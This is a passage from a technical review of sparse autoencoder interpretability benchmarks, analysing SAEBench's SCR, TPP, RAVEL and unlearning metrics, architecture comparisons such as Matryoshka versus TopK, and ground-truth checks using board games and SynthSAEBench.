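$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.35 = 0.43. The score is negative if ablation lowers the classifier's accuracy. SHIFT's improvement from 61.9% to 88.5%, with an oracle at 93.0%, would score 0.86.

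The division makes tasks of different difficulty comparable but magnifies errors when there is little bias to remove. With a gap of 0.35 between the biased classifier and the oracle, a change of 0.01 in accuracy moves the score by 0.03. With a gap of 0.05, the same change moves it by 0.20.

SAEBench uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the unwanted cue. The other four are pairs of Amazon product categories, such as books and CDs, with review sentiment as the unwanted cue. Karvonen and colleagues test values of k from 5 to 500 and use 20 for their main results because it is a practical number for a person to inspect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats 10 as the canonical setting. It reports that a Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 65,000 scores 0.17 at k = 10 and 0.26 at k = 20, so SCR scores from different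 papers are comparable only if the papers use the same k.

A high score is good evidence that a few latents carry most of the gender information the classifier was using and little about profession. A merged "female nurse" latent, for example, would score poorly, because zeroing it would also remove information about profession that the classifier needs.

However, the score depends little on the rest of the SAE. An otherwise arbitrary rotation of the activation space with one axis along the gender direction and another along the sentiment direction would also have a high SCR, even if every other axis were meaningless, because zeroing the right axis would remove most of each cue. There is some reassurance in the earlier paper by Karvonen and colleagues, where Claude judged most of the latents chosen by label to be interpretable, especially in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. But a latent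 needed a rating of only 1 out of 4 to count as interpretable.

A good SAE can also get a low score. If it has split gender into 50 interpretable latents, zeroing 20 of them leaves 30 that still encode gender. SCR also doesn't retrain the classifier, whose threshold was set for activations that still contained gender. After latents that pushed biographies of women towards "nurse" are zeroed, the classifier may predict "professor" too often. In SHIFT, retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 76% to 89%, so the lack of retraining could lower SCR scores substantially.

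### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs two labels per text, including one for an unwanted cue, and few datasets have both. TPP needs only one label per text, so it works with any dataset that has several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

For each class, the experimenter trains a probe to distinguish that class from a mix of the others. They then take one class at a time, zero the latents that contribute most to its probe, and measure the accuracy of all five probes. This time the sign of the contribution matters, because the aim is to remove latents that count as evidence for the class. The score is the drop in the targeted probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others, averaged over classes. If zeroing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the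 other probes' by 0.05 on average, the score for accountants is 0.25.

The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

$A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. In the example, the formula gives −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25. The published scores are positive and higher is better, so the actual calculation must subtract the accuracy after ablation from the accuracy before. The 2024 paper has the same sign problem and takes maximums where SAEBench takes means.

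TPP scores can't get close to 1, because a probe that has lost all information about its class is still right half the time if half of its test texts belong to that class. A drop in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50 would give a score of 0.45, even with no damage to the other probes. The 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE scores only 0.045 at k = 20 and reaches 0.345 at k = 500. The ablation therefore has little effect on the probes unless it removes more latents than a person could inspect.

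A high TPP score shows that related classes depend on largely different latents. A general latent for job titles, for example, would affect all five probes and add nothing to the score. But TPP is a weaker test of completeness than it seems, because a probe can fail well before the concept is gone. Suppose the accountant probe classifies a text as positive when its output is above 0, and its output averages 3 on texts about accountants and −3 on others. The experimenter zeroes latents that supplied 3.5 of the output on accountants and nothing on the others. The average for accountants falls to −0.5, so the probe now classifies most texts as negative and its accuracy drops towards 50%. Yet the two groups still differ by 2.5 on average, and a lower threshold could separate many of the texts.

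An SAE can also get a high score without any abstract concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores for SAEs on the random version of Pythia-1B than for those on the real one. They caution against comparing the two, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. The caution is fair, but a lower starting point leaves less room for a drop, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. The random model's probes may rely mostly on individual words, so that zeroing a few latents for words such as "tax" is enough to make them fail.

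The 2024 paper checked that SCR and TPP scores rise during SAE training, as any measure of quality should. On average, SAEs reached 85% of their final score on the automated SHIFT task in the first tenth of training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found that both scores can fall as training continues, and recommended against using either.

### RAVEL: swapping one fact

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model's answers to test whether an interpretability method can change one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone. In SAEBench's version, the aim might be to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

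The experimenter encodes the token "Paris" from a prompt about its country, and the token "Tokyo" from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a city". They copy the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the modified Paris latents, and replace the original residual stream activation with the result. If the copied latents carry the country and nothing else, the model should output "Japan" as the country of Paris and still output "French" when the prompt is about language. When a name has several tokens, the experimenter edits only the last one.

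Huang and colleagues prefer swapping to arbitrary edits because a swapped-in value, such as the one a latent has on "Tokyo", occurs on a real input, while most values an experimenter could choose never do. A swap also has a definite right answer, whereas after setting the country latents to zero, it isn't clear which country the model should say Paris is in.

To choose which latents to copy, SAEBench follows Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, and learns a binary mask. Each latent gets a trainable number, and together these numbers form a vector $m$. The edited latents are

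$$h' = (1 - \sigma(m/T)) \odot h_{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m/T) \odot h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the temperature $T$ is 1, so most latents are a blend of the two cities. It then falls to 0.0001, which pushes σ to almost exactly 0 or 1, and each latent ends up with either Paris's value or Tokyo's. Half of the 7,000 training examples favour changing the target fact, and the other half favour keeping the other facts. The test uses 3,000 more examples. They cover cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), with a preference for entities and prompts that the model already handles correctly.

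RAVEL has two sub-scores. Cause is the share of prompts about the target fact on which the model gives the new answer. Isolation is the share of prompts about other facts on which it keeps the old one. The disentanglement score is their average:

$$\text{Disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE has a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736, so its disentanglement score, the average of the two, is 0.706. The appendix of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports these figures, but it words the definitions differently from SAEBench and describes isolation as the combined score. The figures still fit SAEBench's definition, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) also gives.

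Because the two goals oppose each other, a mask that copies nothing still averages about 0.5, with isolation close to 1 and cause close to 0. Copying everything should roughly reverse the two scores, but replacing the whole activation scored 0.40 in Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama2-7B. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that runs a similar swap on Llama and Gemma models, also found that replacing the whole vector failed to isolate a fact, with accuracy around or below 50%. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, a score of 0.706 is about 40% of the way to perfect.

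The floor is even higher if some pairs of entities share the target fact. For example, Paris and Rome are on the same continent, so copying nothing counts as successfully changing the continent. If a quarter of the pairs share the target fact, doing nothing scores (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

Chaudhary and Geiger's results suggest that this matters. They tested 40 cities on GPT-2 small, an older and much weaker model. Plain neurons scored between 0.71 and 0.73 in the two layers they report in detail, and the best of the four SAEs they tested scored between 0.70 and 0.73. When the target was the country, the mask replaced 89% of the neurons, which is close to replacing all of them. The model then gave the new country 96% of the time and kept the old continent 46% of the time. In many of the cases where it kept the continent, the two cities were probably on the same one. These results show that a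 score of about 0.7 is possible without an SAE, although scores on GPT-2 are not directly comparable with those on Gemma.

The mask can also copy any number of latents. In the best SAE at layer 1, changing the country meant copying about 70% of the active latents. A high RAVEL score therefore shows that the latents that carry the country can be separated from those that don't, but not that one latent, or even a handful, represents the country. SCR and TPP are stricter in this respect because they limit the number of latents.

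The language model may also limit the score. If it works out the continent from the country in a later layer, changing Paris's country to Japan will also change its continent to Asia, so even a perfect edit of the country will lower isolation. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, with all five supervised methods they tested. In SAEBench, a supervised method reaches 0.87, so the SAE in the example is well short of what is possible, but the best achievable score may still be below 1.

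Reconstruction quality also affects the result. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL doesn't add the SAE's error back after the edit, because Karvonen and colleagues found that doing so often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error on "Paris" still contains information about Paris. Without the error, the model has to answer from the reconstruction alone, which can seriously hurt its accuracy. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, one of Chaudhary and Geiger's SAEs destroyed the model's knowledge of the cities before they had swapped anything.

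### Unlearning

SAEBench's last intervention test measures whether an SAE can help suppress a language model's knowledge of one subject, dangerous biology, without harming its other knowledge. It adapts a method that Farrell and colleagues published in 2024. The test questions come from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice set that researchers use to measure knowledge of this subject.

The experimenter selects latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on ordinary Wikipedia text, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. The model then answers the WMDP-bio questions and questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Both sets include only questions that the unedited model gets right whatever the order of the answer options, so the unedited model's accuracy on them is 1.

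SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE and discards any that bring accuracy on the unrelated subjects down to 0.99 or below. The score is the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining combinations. This is a best case because the settings are chosen using the same questions that determine the score.

This test steers with the latents, whereas SCR and TPP zero them. As in the example with ten gender latents, a strong push on a few latents can outweigh many others that carry the same knowledge. A high score shows that the SAE has some latents that activate on biology and almost never on the other subjects, and that pushing them stops the model from answering, but the model may still have the knowledge.

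Even a crude SAE could pass this way. Suppose it has one latent that is active on any biology text. Forcing that latent to a large negative value might make the model unable to process biology questions, dangerous or harmless. The harm to ordinary biology would hardly affect the score, because human aging is the only closely related subject that the model has to retain. A stricter test would require the model to keep answering harmless biology questions.

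The choice of language model also limits the test. Karvonen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B was competent enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the unlearning score depends on a single subject. They suggest using larger models or test sets that better suit the model's abilities.

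## What eight metrics revealed about 200 autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, compared them on eight metrics, and found that the designs that reconstruct best mostly don't do best on the other metrics. The design that did best with labelled concepts and interventions had only middling reconstruction, and making SAEs wider raised some scores while lowering others.

### The experiment

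Published SAEs differ in training data, training length and many other ways besides design, so it is hard to tell which design is better by comparing them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained all seven designs themselves, at widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M, for a total of 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs. Each SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The designs that don't set L0 directly sometimes missed their targets, so L0 in the results ranges from 20 to about 1,000.

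SAEs of every width were trained on the same data, so each latent in a wider SAE has fewer activations to learn from. At an L0 of 80, 500 million tokens produce 40 billion latent activations. That is an average of about 10 million per latent at the smallest width and 600,000 at the largest, so some weaknesses of the wide SAEs could come from too little training.

Each combination of settings also seems to have only one SAE, so a single good score could be luck. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training any new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing it with baselines over the whole range.

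The evaluation also covered Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16,000 to a million, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All are JumpReLU SAEs, so they can't be used to compare designs, but they extend the results on width and layer.

### Results by architecture

The "best design" column below covers SAEs of width 65,000 on Gemma-2-2B. The width trend for TPP comes from the Gemma Scope SAEs. A dash means there is no clear trend or none was reported separately.

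| Metric | Best design at usual L0 values | Effect of more width | L0 that gives the best scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK | Better | High |
| Autointerp | No clear winner | Better | Low |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Worse | High |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | Matryoshka, or close to it | – | Moderate |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Worse for most designs | Moderate |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Worse | High |
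| RAVEL | Matryoshka | – | High |
| Unlearning | No clear winner | – | – |

Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs perform best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values of 40 to 200. They report a 30–40% lead over other designs on SCR and absorption.

Matryoshka's lead on five metrics probably looks stronger than it is. One of the five is sparse probing, where Karvonen and colleagues called Matryoshka only "near best" in their March 2025 announcement. SCR, TPP and sparse probing also share two datasets, the biographies and the Amazon reviews, so they aren't independent confirmations. Without SCR and TPP, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using, Matryoshka leads on absorption, RAVEL and perhaps sparse probing. Matryoshka was designed to reduce absorption, so its lead there mainly confirms that the design works as intended. RAVEL is better evidence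 of a wider benefit because it uses different data and the language model's own answers.

Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction. At L0 values below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five are about equal. Above 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead on the other metrics. So at an L0 between 100 and 200, Matryoshka keeps most of its advantages with very little loss in reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues note that the advantages are clearest at a width of 65,000 and may shrink or disappear in smaller SAEs.

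ReLU SAEs came last on five metrics: loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. They were about level with the others on unlearning. But ReLU SAEs with a width of 65,000 and an L0 above 200 had the best k = 1 sparse probing scores. This may be because latents in dense SAEs miss fewer cases of a concept, as Chanin and colleagues found with first letters, and the probe can correct for extra activations by raising its cut-off. That should help other dense SAEs too, so it can't be the whole explanation.

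The other five designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal) were all developed to reconstruct better at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues found them hard to tell apart on the rest of the suite. Where they differed, the designs that reconstructed better didn't always score better. For example, P-anneal had consistently less absorption than Gated, although Gated reconstructs better.

The similar scores could mean that better reconstruction doesn't make latents more useful, or that the metrics are too imprecise to show that it does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, lean towards the second explanation because they consider benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in architecture. Either way, the gains in reconstruction since 2024 are weak evidence that SAEs have become better at what people want them for.

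### Wider SAEs

Loss recovered and autointerp scores generally increase with width for every design. Absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also gets worse for most designs but generally improves for Matryoshka. On both Gemma models, the Gemma Scope SAEs also improve on loss recovered and autointerp as width increases up to a million latents, but get worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

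Too little training is unlikely to explain the decline. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the Gemma Scope SAEs trained for much longer than their own, and that absorption increases with training time. An undertrained wide SAE should therefore have less absorption, not more.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs do worse here because of feature splitting. If a wide SAE spreads gender over more latents than a narrow one, zeroing 20 of them removes less of the gender information. Matryoshka SAEs should have less of this problem because their training keeps the early latents general.

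One ReLU result doesn't fit this explanation well. The paper's main text describes Matryoshka as the only design whose disentanglement improves with width, but according to an appendix caption, ReLU's SCR improved too. ReLU SAEs have no mechanism to keep their latents general. They started with the lowest scores of any design, so perhaps those scores had little room to fall.

A rival explanation is that the test is unfair to wide SAEs, because zeroing 20 latents changes 0.12% of an SAE with 16,000 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,000. In the beta release of December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues gave this as a reason why smaller SAEs did better at a fixed number of ablated latents. For the paper, they compared the two widths with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents zeroed. They concluded that the size of the intervention does not explain the decline, because most designs still scored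 lower at the larger width.

This check is weaker than it sounds because it zeroes the same number of latents in both SAEs at each setting, so the wide one always loses a quarter of the share that the narrow one does. A comparison at equal shares would zero 5 latents in the narrow SAE and 20 in the wide one. The check does suggest that wide SAEs don't catch up when the experimenter zeroes more latents, though they should if they only needed a larger budget. Even this is uncertain at 500 latents, where the ablation probably also removes information about profession and the differences between designs no longer follow the pattern at smaller budgets.

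The share of the whole SAE is probably the wrong thing to control for. If 15 latents represent gender in both SAEs, the number of latents for unrelated concepts makes no difference. A fixed budget disadvantages the wide SAE only if it spreads gender over more latents, which is feature splitting, so the two explanations are closer than they appear. Splitting matters a lot to a person who can inspect 20 latents, and less to an automatic method that can handle hundreds.

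### No best sparsity

The best L0 depends on the task, as the table above indicates. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise for a user who needs a single SAE. That range reflects a judgement about how much each metric matters, and someone who cares only about readable descriptions should probably use a lower L0.

TPP and RAVEL scores were best at L0 values above 400, far above the range of 20 to 200 in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. The merged "red triangle" latent is an example. Merging should lower SCR scores for the same reason, but SCR is best at moderate L0 values.

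RAVEL may favour dense SAEs partly because, unlike TPP, it leaves out the reconstruction error, which is smaller at high L0, and doesn't limit the number of latents copied. Both choices would raise a dense SAE's score even if its latents were no better separated.

TPP scores depend strongly on L0, so it is easy to mistake a change in sparsity for a better design. If a new training method produces SAEs with a higher L0, its TPP scores will probably increase even if the method is no better.

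### Training time, layer and language model

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at six points in training, from 0 to 500 million tokens. Many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. The researchers caution that a small increase in a score may reflect a large improvement in quality, and that wide SAEs may benefit from longer training.

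This suggests that a short run is enough for a first look at a new design. Using one to choose between designs would be risky, because metrics level off at different points and absorption is still getting worse. In the beta release, TopK also needed fewer tokens than ReLU to reach a given autointerp score, so a short run would favour TopK.

Scores also depend on the layer. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, sparse probing scores were higher at later layers, and unlearning scores were close to zero at the last layer tested in each model, whatever the width. In the beta release, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs were strictly worse at sparse probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but results were mixed in later ones. The comparison of designs uses one layer per model, so it can't show whether the ranking holds at other layers.

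On Pythia-160M, the trends for reconstruction matched those on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this, too, to the smaller model representing the tested concepts poorly, and they focus on Gemma-2-2B for that reason. The explanation is plausible, but the suite contains only two models, which also differ in family, layer and number of dimensions. Matryoshka's lead on SCR has therefore been shown on only one layer of one language model. Training several designs on a larger model, such as Gemma-2-9B, would test the explanation, which predicts that Matryoshka should lead on SCR there too.

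### Later use

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Researchers who use it often choose only a few of its metrics.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used it to test a change in preprocessing. Whitening transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, which stops the SAE from concentrating on the directions with the most variance. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening, on the same models and layers as SAEBench. The settings they list make 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, with these average scores:

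| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing (k = 1) | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR (k = 20) | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP (k = 20) | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the changes are statistically significant except those in SCR and TPP for TopK. Like Matryoshka training, whitening improves concept detection but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Sarawatula and Klindt recommend considering whitening as a default step.

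The gain in sparse probing looks solid, since it is almost the same for both designs. The gains in SCR and TPP are more doubtful. They appear only in the ReLU SAEs, where each pair shares a penalty coefficient but not necessarily an L0. In the TopK SAEs, where L0 is fixed, neither score changed significantly. Whitening may have raised TPP in the ReLU SAEs partly by making them denser. The reported 372% increase in TPP also starts from a score close to zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below ordinary TopK SAEs.

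Two papers from 2026 use the suite in other ways. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports only RAVEL and the 113-task version of sparse probing, which are among the more reliable metrics. It averages scores over five training runs instead of giving one score per design. In one setting, the average RAVEL score was 0.717 with a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs, so a difference of 0.01 between two single SAEs would mean very little.

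*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses SAEBench for all its metrics, but to study language models that learn from text written by models rather than to evaluate SAEs. This is riskier, because Karvonen and colleagues intend most of their metrics for comparing SAEs on the same language model. If training changes how well a model represents professions, the scores will change even if the SAEs are equally good.

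Matryoshka training has also become popular. It was used for *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a community release of SAEs with 32,000 latents, and for Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the technique in its December announcement, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites reduced absorption as the reason for using it.

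But the technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), contains no SAEBench scores. It evaluates the SAEs with curves of reconstruction against L0, how often latents activate, and its own autointerp test. McDougall and colleagues explain that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for SAE quality. They list whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting as an open problem, and say they are less excited about research into new SAE architectures. Three co-authors also worked on SAEBench, so the use of Matryoshka training isn't independent support for the suite's results. It does show that people who know the suite well were willing to act on the absorption result, but not that they think a release needs the full set of metrics.

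### The case against a single score

Karvonen and colleagues reject combining the metrics into a single score per SAE, though it would simplify comparisons, because users have different priorities, the metrics have different scales, and some are noisier than others. They think any combination would need arbitrary weights and could hide important trade-offs.

Converting each metric to a common scale and giving noisy metrics less weight are standard ways to handle differences in scale and noise. Choosing the weights is harder, as the whitening results show. For the TopK SAEs, whitening lowers the plain average of the five scores by less than 0.002, but the average percentage change is an increase of about 1%. Both calculations seem reasonable, but they give opposite answers about whether whitening helps, and both hide a clear gain in sparse probing and a clear loss in reconstruction. For the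 ReLU SAEs, the average percentage change is 85%, nearly all of it from TPP.

A combined score would still be useful if the metrics mostly agreed, since the weights would then make little difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured how similarly different metrics rank the same SAEs. For a set with large differences in design and L0, the rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For a set of Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, it was 0.08. If an average combines $n$ metrics with a typical correlation of ρ between them, its expected correlation with an average of $n$ other metrics of the same kind is

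$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With eight metrics, this is 0.86 for the first set and 0.41 for the second. These figures are rough because each set contained only four kinds of SAE. They suggest that a combined score could separate very different SAEs fairly well, but that for close variants the score would depend heavily on which metrics it included.

The argument against a single score is strongest for comparisons between small variations on a design, which are the ones researchers make most often. It is weaker for a case like ReLU, which is last on five metrics and would lose under most weights. The choice between BatchTopK and Matryoshka depends on whether the user cares more about reconstruction or about separate concepts, so an average of the metrics can't show which one to use.

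Counting Matryoshka as best on five of eight metrics is a combined score that weights every metric equally and ignores the size of each lead. The count therefore depends on which metrics the suite includes. Four of the eight are intervention tests, and Matryoshka leads on three of them. If the suite had kept only RAVEL from those four and added three more reconstruction metrics, Matryoshka would have led on three of eight with the same SAEs.

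## Checks against known answers and deliberately broken autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs lead on most of SAEBench's metrics, but this only matters if the metrics measure how good an SAE is. Researchers can check the metrics in two ways. They can use a setting where they know the true features and see whether SAEs that recover more of them score higher. They can also damage an SAE on purpose and see whether its scores drop sharply. The second check is easier to run on a real language model, because researchers can be sure that scrambling an SAE's weights makes it worse without knowing the true features.

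### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues took their known answers from chess and Othello. They used two small transformers trained only on game transcripts, 16 million human games for chess and 20 million games of random legal moves for Othello. The transcripts list moves such as "Nf3" and never show the board. Even so, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes on its activations can recover which piece is on which square. The model evidently keeps track of the board, so the board's properties are a natural list of things for an SAE to find. The chess list has 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". The Othello list has 128. A second chess list contains tactical properties, such as a pinned piece, which the researchers chose from their knowledge of the game.

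They trained over 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. The first score, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1\!\left(h_i > t\, h_i^{\max};\ g\right)$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, and latent $i$ counts as active when its value $h_i$ exceeds a share $t$ of its maximum.

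The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the latents together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers identify every latent that indicates some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever one of its latents is active and compare the predicted board with the real one.

Even when researchers know every correct answer, they have to decide what makes a latent good, because a latent can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other. For example, a latent for a common opening position is inactive on most boards with a white pawn on e4, so it adds little to coverage. But when it is active, it gives the location of many pieces, which helps board reconstruction.

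The answer key also describes the game, and the model may organise its knowledge differently. If the model tracks which squares are under attack, an SAE that finds those features gets no credit unless they are in the answer key. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. The results may also not carry over to language models, and SAEBench's own tests, which rely on text about professions, reviews and cities, can't run on these game models.

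### A supervised dictionary for one task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a good answer themselves for a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". Earlier research had identified the circuit, the parts of the model that do this. The 2024 paper describes each prompt by three attributes: the names of the indirect object (Ann) and the subject (Tom), and the order in which the names appear.

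They then used labels to compute one feature for each possible value of each attribute, at every location in the circuit. As few as three active features could approximate an activation well. Replacing one feature with another precisely changed the corresponding attribute, such as the subject's name.

This dictionary is a useful reference for SAEs. If an SAE does badly on the task, the reason can't be that the activations have no sparse, editable description, because the dictionary is one. But the approach only works when someone already knows which attributes matter, and nobody could list them for ordinary text. An SAE might also divide the information differently. A latent for "Ann comes first" combines two attributes, so it would look wrong next to the reference, although it might reasonably describe what the model does.

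### SynthSAEBench

With SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do without a language model and generate activations from features that they define. There are 16,384 features, each with its own random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Generating one activation takes four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common ones have a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
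2. Give each active feature a strength.
3. Apply the hierarchy. It contains 10,880 of the features, in 128 trees that each have one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature stays active only if its parent is active, in the way that "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one of four siblings can be active, and its strength depends on the parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant.

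An average activation has 34 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

Two scores compare an SAE with the truth. GT-MCC measures how well the decoder directions match the true ones. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosine similarity:

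$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$ and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, both with length one. GT-F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and averages the F1 scores. A latent can point in the right direction and still be active too often, which lowers GT-F1 but leaves GT-MCC unchanged.

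Matryoshka SAEs did best on both recovery scores despite poor reconstruction, which is the pattern SAEBench found on Gemma-2-2B. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. This gave the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but poor recovery scores. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell.

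The agreement about Matryoshka supports SAEBench's ranking, although the benchmark has a built-in hierarchy, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same overall pattern when they varied the depth of the hierarchy and several other settings. However, basic ReLU SAEs had the best GT-MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

However, Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and got a very different order from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With a target L0 of 100, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.5 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and the two teams measured similarity differently, which may partly explain this. But Matryoshka's position relative to BatchTopK and JumpReLU also changed, so the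 best design seems to depend on how people train and score it, even when the features are known.

### Which metrics agree with the truth

The May 2026 audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench to test metrics instead of designs. Its author, David Chanin, also worked on SynthSAEBench and SAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests:

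- In sparse probing, the probe detects whether a feature is active, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- In TPP, four sibling features take the place of related professions.
- In SCR, one feature is the target and a feature from another tree is the unwanted cue.

Autointerp and RAVEL can't be tested with artificial features, because there is no text for autointerp's judge to read and no language model to answer RAVEL's questions about entities such as Paris.

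If a metric works, SAEs with a higher GT-MCC should get higher scores. The table gives the Spearman correlations across the 35 SAEs, for features that the SAEs should have learned:

| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
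| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the only one of the three with a clearly positive correlation at every setting. With 35 SAEs, the 95% confidence interval around +0.70 runs from about 0.48 to 0.84, so the relationship is real, but its strength is uncertain.

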